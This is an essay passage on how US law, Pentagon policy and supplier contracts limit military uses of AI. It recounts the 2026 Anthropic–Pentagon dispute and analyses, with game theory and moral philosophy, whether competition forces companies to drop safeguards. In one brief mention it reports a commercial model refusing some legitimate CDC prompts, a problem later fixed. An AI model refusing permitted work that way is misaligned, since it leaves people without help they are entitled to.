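# Limiting military uses of AI by law in the United States, and the argument that competition defeats restraint by one company alone

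## How military use of AI was governed before 2026, and the dispute that brought in Congress

The US armed forces use artificial intelligence in weapons, intelligence work and office tasks, and they buy the most capable models from private companies. Before 2026, Congress had passed very little law on how they may use those models. Most of the limits came from the Department of Defense's own policies, and a few came from its contracts with developers. Early in 2026 the department told its suppliers to give up the contractual limits. Anthropic refused to give up two of them. The government then cut ties with the company, and members of Congress began writing bills. The Trump administration calls the department the Department of War, so many of the documents use that name.

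### Where a limit can sit

How long a limit on military AI lasts depends largely on who can remove it. A statute stays in force until Congress repeals or amends it, and the Secretary of Defense cannot waive it unless Congress wrote a waiver into it. Defense Department policy is much easier to change, because the secretary or deputy secretary signs it and a successor can rewrite it without asking Congress. A limit in a supplier's contract binds the department only because the department agreed to it. It also covers only that supplier's product, so if the department dislikes the terms, it can buy from someone else.

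The Pentagon's AI ethics principles, which the Secretary of Defense adopted by memorandum in February 2020, are an example of policy with no statute behind it. They require AI to be "responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable". "Governable" includes the ability to switch off a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways.

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is policy too, though far more detailed. Its central rule is that weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026), which does research for Congress, explained in March that a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate on its own. The rule does not require a person to approve each shot, though people often think it does.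 The same office's *Defense Primer* (2026) states that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has never had a clear definition.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if the operator can override it. A semi-autonomous system engages only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has already selected. So a missile sent against a particular formation of enemy tanks is semi-autonomous, while a drone sent to look for any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because a type of target is not a specific group.

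Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The officials check, among other things, that the weapon will operate only within the time and area its commander intended, that realistic testing supports its reliability, and that lawyers have reviewed it. Some weapons are exempt, such as supervised systems that defend a base or ship by shooting at incoming objects. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for "urgent military need".

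The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities or to systems that are not weapon systems. The second exclusion matters for language models because decision-support software, which finds or ranks targets and leaves the decision to a person, can influence a strike without being a weapon under the directive. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes closing this gap by treating the software that selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right.

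### What the military does with general-purpose models

The military acquired general-purpose models through fairly ordinary procurement. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The money was for "agentic" workflows, in which a model uses software tools to carry out a series of steps. The office was already giving headquarters staff access to general-purpose models, and had built some into data platforms such as the Maven Smart System. In December the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform meant for all 3 million of its personnel, according to GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

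Until early 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud, as Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, listed intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's uses. These uses mostly involve reading, drafting, planning and recommending, which is very different from a robot picking its own targets. But one project that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in January 2026 would go further, developing AI agents for work running "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it.

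The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the August ruling in Anthropic's suit against the government, gives the best account of the company's safeguards. Anthropic trains its models to refuse some requests, and in 2025 its commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a problem the company then worked with the agency to fix. Military users had a separate version, Claude Gov. The usage policy, Anthropic's rules on what customers may do, limited them only by contract. Anthropic could not see their prompts, so it might never have known if the department had broken the terms. It also could not alter or shut down a deployed model, and had no technical means of enforcing the policy.

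### The demand for "any lawful use"

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the department were discussing how to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The department asked Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic's policy for the military was already looser than its commercial one, and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Mass domestic surveillance, which US law does not define, roughly means collecting or analysing data on many people in the country without suspecting any of them individually.

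On 9 January 2026 Hegseth made the request a general rule. In *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026) he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and presented military AI as a race in which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He also told the CDAO to align existing AI policy with the strategy, and set up a monthly board that can waive "non-statutory requirements" that slow things down.

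These changes mean that a great deal depends on statute, because a contract with an "any lawful use" clause forbids only what the law forbids. Where the law has no rule, the remaining limits are the department's own policies, and Hegseth had just announced that those were open to revision.

Amodei's public statement of 26 February gave a different reason for each restriction. He argued that surveillance law was out of date. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can now assemble them into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and at scale. Because the law permits this, a promise to obey the law does not protect against it. He said that fully autonomous weapons, which he defined as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely", might one day prove critical to national defence, but that today's models were not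 reliable enough to power them. It seems to me too easy to reply to this second argument that the Pentagon's own testing and senior review exist to judge whether a weapon is reliable.

The Pentagon's case was about who decides how the military uses AI. According to Castro (2026), in *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, the department held that obeying the law is the government's responsibility and that a vendor should not rule out uses the law allows. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the Pentagon also said it did not intend to conduct mass surveillance or use fully autonomous AI weapons, which were the uses Anthropic wanted to rule out.

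The department also had a more practical worry. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told the department at a meeting on 4 December to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to a restriction. The District Court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond the usage policy. Still, I think the department's objection is strongest here, because a commander in an emergency may see such a call as a veto even if the company sees it as flexibility.

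The dispute worsened over Claude's use in the US raid in Venezuela. Fortune (2026) reported that an executive at Palantir, a defence software company, took a query from Anthropic as disapproval of that use and passed it on to the Pentagon. Anthropic denied raising any concerns beyond routine technical matters. The court record does not establish what the query was about, but neither side disputes that Amodei told the Pentagon, before it acted against the company, that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the raid.

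### The deadline and the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the department had many other vendors, who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from its sensitive systems. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied the company was a danger to national security, while the second implied its product was essential to it. He refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede", but accepted that the department could choose another contractor.

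At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. He accused the company of trying to "STRONG-ARM" the department. About an hour later, Hegseth wrote that the department must have "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose" and that Anthropic's true aim was "to seize veto power" over military operations. He announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day.

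The formal letter, dated 3 March, was much narrower than Hegseth's post. It excluded Anthropic from procurements involving national security systems but did not restrict contractors' unrelated business. Michael's supporting memorandum described Claude as a "black box controlled by a hostile party" that Anthropic might disable or alter during a war. Yet on 4 March, the day the letter arrived, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract: "I think we are very close here." That email is hard to reconcile with a sincere fear of sabotage. In August the court held the designation unlawful but left the department free to choose its vendors.

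Anthropic's conduct was also imperfect. In a leaked internal post, Amodei called much of OpenAI's and the department's messaging "straight up lies". He apologised for the tone in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) and said the post did not reflect his considered views.

### The June memorandum

Meanwhile, the Pentagon was revising its own policies, and in April it approved unpublished guidance on how the military picks targets. In the guidance, the Pentagon envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

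On 5 June, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, and no public report of a new version seems to have appeared by early December.

The memorandum also addressed the dispute with Anthropic, without naming the company. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can prevent the use of an AI system the military depends on, or disable or change it without the government's approval. As far as the law permits, they must end contracts with companies that show a repeated pattern of conduct at odds with the memorandum's policies, though agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) read this as an order to terminate contracts with AI companies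 that wish to limit how the government uses their products. It could also be read more narrowly, as aimed only at technical kill switches, which Anthropic did not have.

On surveillance, Trump's memorandum barred "unauthorized or unlawful" activities and made commanders and agency heads accountable for civil liberties. EPIC, a privacy group, dismissed such assurances as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw the memorandum as one of two June directives that signalled a more cautious stance. The memorandum contains real commitments to testing and human accountability. But its ban on unlawful surveillance does not cover the data purchases that worried Amodei, since those are lawful, and it states that it creates no right enforceable in court.

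### Why the dispute reached Congress

Even before the deadline, advocacy groups were asking Congress to investigate. In a letter reported in Axios' *Congress urged to probe Pentagon-Anthropic clash* (2026), they wrote that Americans "should not have to rely on a private company" as the last line of defence for their rights. Castro, whose think tank counts corporations among its supporters, was more sympathetic to the Pentagon but reached a similar conclusion. He thought the department should have the final say over lawful use, but warned that if contract pressure can remove guardrails, people will treat them as negotiable. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, noted that the judge had declined to rule on surveillance, autonomous weapons or how far "all lawful uses" extends, and argued that those questions belong to Congress.

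By March Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, was drafting limits on both uses Anthropic had refused, according to Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying*. Democrats hoped to attach such limits to the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law that sets defence policy. Some Republicans also objected to the administration's treatment of Anthropic, which Senator Thom Tillis called "sophomoric", but that did not mean they would vote to restrict the military.

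The need for a law depends on whether companies can maintain limits on their own when their customer can switch to a rival. If they can't, what could a statute do that a contract or a directive could not, and could Congress pass one?

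## The argument that competition for contracts makes companies drop safeguards

The argument that no company can resist the Pentagon for long has four premises. It concerns safeguards written into contracts, such as Anthropic's ban on mass domestic surveillance, rather than trained refusals or technical controls.

1. The contracts matter to the companies.
2. The buyer prefers fewer limits.
3. Rival suppliers are close substitutes, and at least one of them will accept the buyer's terms.
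4. A company that refuses therefore loses the work, and the use it objected to happens anyway.

The buyer's preference is the easiest of these to support. In a January speech that Castro quotes, Hegseth said, "We will not employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars." The argument assumes only that the Pentagon dislikes restrictions on military use, which it could do without planning to break them. The speech doesn't show that the Pentagon wanted to do the things Anthropic prohibited, and the Pentagon denied that it intended to.

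It is harder to say how much the contracts matter. Anthropic stood to lose more than its award of up to $200 million, because the ban Hegseth announced would also have cut it off from military contractors. For a large developer, the punishment for refusing may well matter more than the contract.

Whether rivals are close substitutes depends on how long the buyer can wait. In February 2026 they were not, because Claude was still the only model running in the Pentagon's classified cloud. By September, the Pentagon's technology chief said that 90% of the classified AI workload had left Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). So a supplier that is hard to replace has some bargaining power, but perhaps only for a few months. Anthropic had also offered to help with the move to another provider, which made its refusal less disruptive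 for the Pentagon (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*).

If one company refuses to let the Pentagon use its model for mass surveillance, a willing rival can permit it. Whether "the use happens anyway" then depends on the Pentagon's own policies, the law and what the Pentagon wants to do.

### A prediction, an excuse and a case for law

People draw three different conclusions from these premises, and the three are easy to confuse. The first is a prediction that suppliers will give up their safeguards. The second is an excuse, that a company may as well sell the military an unrestricted model because someone is going to do so anyway. The third is an argument for law, that a safeguard will last only if a rule binds every supplier or binds the military itself.

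The premises fairly directly support the prediction that companies will drop safeguards, since it is only a claim about behavior. Excusing a company that drops them requires a further moral claim, roughly that it is acceptable to do something harmful if it would happen anyway. The case for a law requires showing instead that the use is bad enough to forbid and that Congress can write a rule that does more good than harm.

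The four premises give no reason to prefer one of these additions to the other. Someone could accept both, and sell without restrictions while lobbying for a statute, or reject both. For example, a Pentagon official might agree with every premise and welcome the result, believing that vendors should never have limited lawful uses.

A company's position on legislation is a rough test of whether it is sincere when it blames competition for dropping a safeguard. If it would prefer to keep the safeguard, and signs a contract without it only because a rival otherwise would, it should want Congress to bind the rival too. A company that signs and also lobbies against any common rule probably didn't value the safeguard much, or else thinks Congress would write the rule badly.

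### A contract worth 100

A small example shows when the prediction holds. Two suppliers compete for a contract worth 100. If both keep their safeguards, or both drop them, they split the contract equally. If only one drops them, it takes the whole contract. Dropping safeguards costs a company r, which covers damage to its reputation, the loss of staff and the betrayal of its own principles. One company's payoffs are then:

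| | Rival keeps | Rival drops |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep safeguards** | 50 | 0 |
| **Drop safeguards** | 100 − r | 50 − r |

Whatever its rival does, a company that drops safeguards gains an extra 50 and loses r, so the outcome depends only on whether r is above or below 50.

Suppose r is 20. If its rival keeps its safeguards, a company gets 80 by dropping its own and 50 by keeping them. If the rival drops its safeguards, the company gets 30 by dropping its own and 0 by keeping them. Dropping is better in both cases, which game theorists call a dominant strategy. Both companies therefore drop their safeguards and get 30 each, although they would have had 50 each if both had kept them. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it is what people usually mean by a race to the bottom, in which competitors lower their standards to win business and all end up with lower standards than they would have chosen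 together.

Now suppose r is 60. If its rival keeps its safeguards, a company gets 40 by dropping its own and 50 by keeping them. If its rival drops them, the company gets −10 by dropping its own and 0 by keeping them. Keeping is now the dominant strategy. The companies still compete just as hard for the same contract from the same buyer, but neither drops its safeguards.

The size of r is therefore crucial, and it changes over time. In 2018 a staff revolt pushed Google out of Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, but by 2026 Google had followed OpenAI and xAI into agreeing to military use of its models, as Fortune (2026) recounted in May. Companies can still lose by agreeing. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, had left over the controversy. The loss may be smaller for a company that follows than for one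 that goes first, because the public pays most attention to the first. If a company would lose 60 by going first and 40 by following, neither company wants to start, but each will follow if the other does.

### How a penalty changes the outcome

In the real dispute the Pentagon also threatened to punish the company that refused. Keep r at 60, and subtract 30 from any company that keeps its safeguards after its rival has dropped them:

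| | Rival keeps | Rival drops |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep safeguards** | 50 | −30 |
| **Drop safeguards** | 40 | −10 |

Each company now does best by making the same choice it expects from its rival, so neither keeping safeguards nor dropping them is dominant any more. Both outcomes, in which all companies keep their safeguards or all drop them, are stable because no company can do better by switching alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses game theory to study AI safety risks, matches capability races to the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt.

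If p is the probability that its rival keeps its safeguards, a company expects 50p − 30(1 − p) from keeping its own and 40p − 10(1 − p) from dropping them. Keeping them is better only if p is above two thirds. A company that has no idea what its rival will do, and so sets p at one half, expects 10 from keeping its safeguards and 15 from dropping them. It therefore drops them, even though it would have kept them if there had been no penalty.

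This penalty can work without ever being imposed, because neither stable outcome has a lone refuser. Its effect also depends on its falling only on a lone refuser. If the Pentagon could punish every company that refused, even when all of them did, dropping safeguards would again be the dominant strategy for any r below 80. But that threat would be hard to believe, because the Pentagon needs a supplier.

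On 27 February, the day of Hegseth's deadline, Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that more than 200 employees of the two companies had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's limits. The signatories accused the Pentagon of dividing the companies by making each fear that a rival would give in. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote, as quoted more fully in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. In the example, they were trying to raise p, the chance that a rival holds firm. Reassurance can work if dropping safeguards costs the companies more than 50. If it costs them only 20, reassurance does not help, because a company that knows its rival will hold firm can earn 80 by defecting.

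### What a common rule changes, and what the example leaves out

If Congress forbids the military to use AI in the way the safeguard was meant to prevent, no supplier can win business by permitting that use, so the two companies split the contract whatever their terms. If r is 20, each company gets 50 instead of 30. If r is 60 and lone refusers are penalized, neither company has to guess any longer what the other will do. This is what Castro means when he says that guardrails grounded in law can become "stable expectations". If r is 60 and there is no penalty, the law makes no difference to these two companies, but it would matter if a less scrupulous one entered the market.

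Congress could instead let companies drop safeguards but fine those that do. If r is 20, any fine above 30 would make keeping safeguards a company's best choice, whatever its competitors do.

If the example has more than two suppliers, one company may drop its safeguards while the others keep theirs, which the slogan about a race to the bottom leaves out. With r still at 60 and four companies competing, as many as the Pentagon gave awards to in July 2025, each gets 25 if all keep their safeguards. A company that drops them alone gets 40, so one of the four will. A second company that followed would get 50 − 60 = −10, so it would rather keep its safeguards and get nothing. That leaves one unrestricted supplier and three companies without contracts. More competition makes it more likely that some company gives in, but it does not follow that all will, and one may be enough for the Pentagon.

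The example also assumes that the Pentagon will buy restricted models if nobody offers anything else. Hegseth's order to put "any lawful use" into every contract suggests that it won't. If the Pentagon would buy no restricted models, two companies that both keep their safeguards get 0 each, and at r = 60 either could earn 40 by dropping its safeguards first. The order is also a common rule, and it pushes every supplier towards dropping its limits.

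Other buyers can push a company to keep its safeguards or to drop them. If civilian customers prefer a company that stands up to the military, the business it would lose by giving in is part of r. Defence contractors afraid of losing Pentagon work add to the penalty for refusing.

Companies that compete for contracts repeatedly can punish each other for dropping safeguards. Suppose a similar contract comes up every year, r is 20, and each company keeps its safeguards until the other drops them, then drops its own permanently. Dropping first gains a company 30 this year and loses it 20 in every later year. If the chance of another round is always at least 60%, a company does at least as well by keeping its safeguards. This only works if companies can see what their rivals have signed, which is not easy with defence contracts, and if the company that kept its safeguards can still compete in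 later rounds. A company excluded from the market for refusing to drop its safeguards cannot retaliate.

Instead of buying a model, the government could also build its own or adapt an open-weight one, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Suppliers who refused together would then have much less leverage, and a law that applied only to suppliers would leave a large gap. A law that applied to the military would cover any model it used.

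### Formal models of AI races

Researchers were modelling races between AI developers long before those developers signed contracts with the Pentagon. In the best-known model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

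A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ sets how much skill matters compared with skimping on safety.

Take the case where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cost is that the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and would now be riskier by ε. That comes to ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal, which gives

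s = μ / (en)

or complete safety if μ is at least en. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose s = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If there are two teams and enmity falls by half, it drops to zero.

Surprisingly, the risk of disaster in this model can rise when teams know more about each other's capabilities. For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, the risk is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and about 42% if both know both. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up, and a leader that can see a rival close behind takes risks to stay ahead. The risk is always lowest when neither team knows any capabilities, but which of the other two cases is riskier depends on e and μ. With both at 0.5, the risk is 67% when the teams know both capabilities and 78% when each knows only its own.

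This model describes accidents during development, so it applies to military contracts only by analogy, though parts of the analogy are useful. Enmity corresponds to how bad a company thinks it would be for a rival to get the work. An "any lawful use" clause resembles a very low μ, because if accepting the clause is a condition of sale, a company that keeps a restriction cannot make up for it by offering a more capable AI system. In the model, teams take no precautions as μ approaches zero.

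The result on information does not apply to the employees' letter, because Armstrong and colleagues varied what teams know about each other's capabilities, whereas the employees wanted companies to know each other's intentions. In a stag hunt, knowing the others' intentions can make restraint possible.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written while all three were at OpenAI, put these intentions at the centre. A company "cooperates" if it keeps up an acceptable investment in responsible development, and "defects" if it doesn't. Let a be its payoff when both companies cooperate, b when it cooperates alone, c when it defects alone and d when both defect. It should cooperate if

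pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d

where p is its confidence that the other will cooperate. This is the inequality behind the two-thirds threshold above, with a = 50, b = −30, c = 40 and d = −10.

The inequality gives five ways to encourage cooperation. Companies can trust each other more (higher p), gain more when everyone cooperates (higher a), lose less when they cooperate alone (higher b), gain less from exploiting others (lower c), or suffer more when everyone defects (lower d). The Pentagon's threat lowered b. A statute mainly lowers c and d, by removing the reward for dropping safeguards or adding a fine.

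Askell and colleagues also asked why drug companies, which gain a great deal from reaching the market early, do not all race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible explanation was that regulation, liability and customers together raise the "bottom" to a level most people find acceptable. They noted that one-shot games make cooperation look harder than it is, because real companies meet repeatedly. They also assumed that companies care only about profit, in order to study a bad case, and warned that this assumption can be self-fulfilling. The warning applies to the Pentagon dispute too, because p falls if every executive hears that rivals are bound to give in.

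In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in such a race responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. If companies behave similarly, the suppliers most likely to drop safeguards are those trying to catch up with an incumbent. But participants who choose "unsafe" in a laboratory game don't lose staff or reputation, so r is probably much lower for them than for a real company.

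*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) sets out the rules of a similar game. Safe development moves a company forward by 1 each round and unsafe development by 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds and nine on average. Unsafe development brings a larger gain in every round, but each unsafe choice adds to the risk that the company loses everything at the end. That risk gives a selfish company a reason to be careful. Suppliers to the military may lack this reason, because if the military misuses a model, most of the harm falls on the people it watches or attacks.

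*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that if a company that waits is just as likely to suffer total loss in a shared catastrophe as one that goes ahead, waiting offers no protection and the only rational strategy is to race. This is a mathematical version of the argument that "someone else will do it." It depends heavily on the assumption that one company's restraint has no effect on the risk.

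### Whether competition leads to the bottom

The argument so far treats the loss of safeguards as a bad outcome. Some economists and lawyers would object that competition is meant to give buyers what they want, and normally does. The phrase "race to the bottom" became common largely through a debate over this same question in American company law.

A US company can incorporate in any state, and that state's law then governs its internal affairs. In 1974 William Cary argued that states were competing for incorporations by letting managers take advantage of shareholders, in what he called a "race for the bottom". Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that state law offers what shareholders want, so the competition is a "race to the top", as Ahdieh (2012) summarises the exchange.

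In *The State of State Competition for Incorporations Revisited*, Kahan (2023) calls the extreme version of Cary's claim clearly false, since managers have not taken all of the shareholders' wealth. He also finds the extreme version of Winter's claim hard to maintain, and thinks the evidence is almost certain to be inconclusive. His most useful point is that the direction of the race depends on who makes the choice inside the company and what they stand to gain from it, and has little to do with competition between states.

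Competition among suppliers of military AI tends to deliver what the person choosing the supplier wants. In 2026 that person was largely Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who wanted fewer restrictions. A different secretary could make suppliers compete on reliability or auditing, which would strengthen safeguards. Anthropic had hoped for similar competition among developers, which it called a "race to the top."

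Richard Revesz attacked the idea more broadly in a 1992 article about environmental regulation. People wanted federal minimum standards because they feared that states would allow too much pollution in order to attract factories. Revesz (1997), in *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation*, restates his case in four points. States competing for factories are selling the right to locate there, and competition to sell goods is usually healthy. In the leading economic model of such competition, states choose the best standards for their residents. Where the model's assumptions fail, standards could be too strict as easily as too lax. And if federal law stops states from competing over pollution, they will compete over something else, such as taxes or other regulations.

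The opening step is close to the Pentagon's position that an elected government is buying a product, so suppliers should compete to meet its terms. The best answer is that the harm falls on people who are not party to the deal. An American whose movements end up in a government database has no say in the contract. Revesz himself accepts federal regulation where pollution crosses state lines, for a similar reason. But the Pentagon, unlike a factory owner, answers to voters, if only indirectly. That reply is stronger for uses the public can see than for classified ones.

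His last step is a real problem for the case for law. If Congress banned two uses of AI and left everything else open, suppliers could still compete to please the Pentagon by removing trained refusals, cutting back on testing, or giving up the right to ask how the military uses their models. The ban could still be worthwhile, since the two uses may be much worse than these other concessions, but a statute this narrow would protect only the limits written into it.

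### "If we don't, someone else will"

Whether "someone else will do it anyway" is a good excuse depends more on ethics than on economics. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in 1975, in a paper that later appeared in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if the research didn't happen, but says, truthfully, that someone else will take the job if he doesn't. Glover points out that this argument would excuse a great deal, even contract killing, since someone will always be willing to do it. Yet he thinks the argument is hard for anyone who judges actions by their consequences to answer.

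Glover argues that asking what would happen if everyone did the same does not defeat the scientist's argument. Following the philosopher David Lyons, he says the question has to include all the relevant facts, so it becomes what would happen if every scientist took such a job when an equally good replacement was waiting. Nothing would change, as the scientist said. Philosophers have proposed versions of the test that leave out how other people will behave, but Glover objects that following these can lead to disaster. For example, a country that ignored its rivals' reactions might disarm alone and be destroyed.

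Glover puts more weight on side effects. A scientist who refuses can do useful work instead, influence colleagues, and campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. These considerations are stronger for a large AI company, whose refusal gets far more attention than one scientist's. Glover admits they won't always be enough to justify refusing. If the scientist is unknown, has a large family and can't find other work, taking the job may have better consequences.

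Refusals can also spread. Glover compares this to a run on a currency, in which each person who stops buying weakens confidence and leads others to stop. He calls such processes spirals, and they can go up as well as down. When one company keeps a safeguard, it becomes a little harder for the next company to drop its own, and dropping one has the opposite effect. In the worked example, each company's choice changes p and r for the others.

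A company that adds only slightly to the pressure to drop safeguards may still deserve some blame. Glover imagines 100 bandits who each steal one villager's lunch. The next week, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every one of the 100 villagers' bowls. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, but they all go just as hungry, and Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a share of the harm. He contrasts this with voting, where an extra vote for a candidate who has already won changes nothing. If the Pentagon needs only one willing supplier, a second company's signature is like the extra vote, unless it also weakens the industry's norms a little, which would make it more like taking a bean.

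Some people would refuse whatever the consequences. Glover discusses a principle from the novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn that the lie may come into the world, but not through me. Amodei's statement that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" accept the Pentagon's terms sounds similar, although he also gave practical reasons. Glover objects that refusing to do wrong ourselves may harm other people. If Anthropic's model were the most reliable available, withdrawing it could leave soldiers and civilians depending on a less reliable one.

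Glover tests this against a case from Bernard Williams. Soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives, and offer to free nineteen if a visitor shoots one. Williams said that the answer was not obvious, not that the visitor should refuse. He also said that someone who treats their own moral revulsion as just an unpleasant feeling loses part of their integrity. Glover replies that people can decide on reflection that a feeling is mistaken without losing their integrity. He adds that we can admire the character of someone who refuses and still think the refusal was wrong.

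Anthropic has used a version of the excuse itself. In the same week as the deadline, it dropped a commitment to pause training if its models became too powerful for it to control. It argued that if responsible developers paused while less careful ones continued, the result could be "a world that is less safe" (Duffy and Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*). The two decisions don't flatly contradict each other, because giving up one customer does a company much less harm than falling behind in the whole field. But Anthropic used its rivals' likely behavior to justify dropping the commitment and refused to reason that way in the other case, so it can't reject that kind of reasoning in general.

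The excuse that a competitor would have signed anyway is weakest when several companies use it together. Suppose two suppliers each sign for this reason, and each is right about the other. Neither could have prevented the outcome alone, but they could have prevented it together, at least if the Pentagon had no third option. Neither excuse is a reason to think the outcome is acceptable. If both companies regret it, they have good reason to ask for a rule that binds them both.

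## What AI companies did when the argument was put to the test

Several AI companies loosened their rules on military work well before the Pentagon demanded "any lawful use". Google's reversal was the most complete. After roughly 4,000 employees signed a petition against Project Maven in 2018, Google let the contract expire and pledged not to develop AI for weapons. It dropped that pledge in February 2025, citing "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal*.

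Google itself blamed competition, though apparently competition for leadership in AI generally, not for Pentagon contracts. The pledge had not kept it out of defence work either, since it won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract in December 2022. A simpler explanation is that military work had become more worthwhile for Google. The Maven contract was worth only a few million dollars, which was little reason to endure a revolt by thousands of staff. By 2025 the Pentagon had far more to spend on AI and Google's staff had less power, so the contract in the earlier example had grown and r, the cost to a company of dropping its safeguards, had shrunk. Google might have changed its mind for those reasons even with no rival bidding.

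OpenAI changed its usage policy earlier, in January 2024, when it deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons. It said it wanted to allow national-security work such as cybersecurity. The old wording ruled out that work too, so OpenAI may partly have been correcting a rule it had drafted too broadly.

In November 2024, Meta made an exception to its general ban on military use of Llama, its open-weight model, and opened it to US defence agencies and contractors. Meta gives Llama away, so contract revenue can hardly have been the main motive. The announcement came days after reports that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an older version. Meta could not stop anyone who had already downloaded the model from using it, and letting the US military use it too was an easy response to the embarrassment.

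All three companies moved in the direction the argument predicts, but worry about China and a friendlier attitude to defence work in Silicon Valley could have produced the same pattern. Google also made one move in the opposite direction. On 11 February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice control for swarms of autonomous drones, after advancing in the competition. Google said it lacked the resources, but The Next Web reported that records reviewed by Bloomberg showed the decision followed an internal ethics review. Google seems to distinguish between building a weapon and selling a general-purpose model that a customer might use in one, and it was prepared to lose business to avoid building a weapon.

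### What the other suppliers signed

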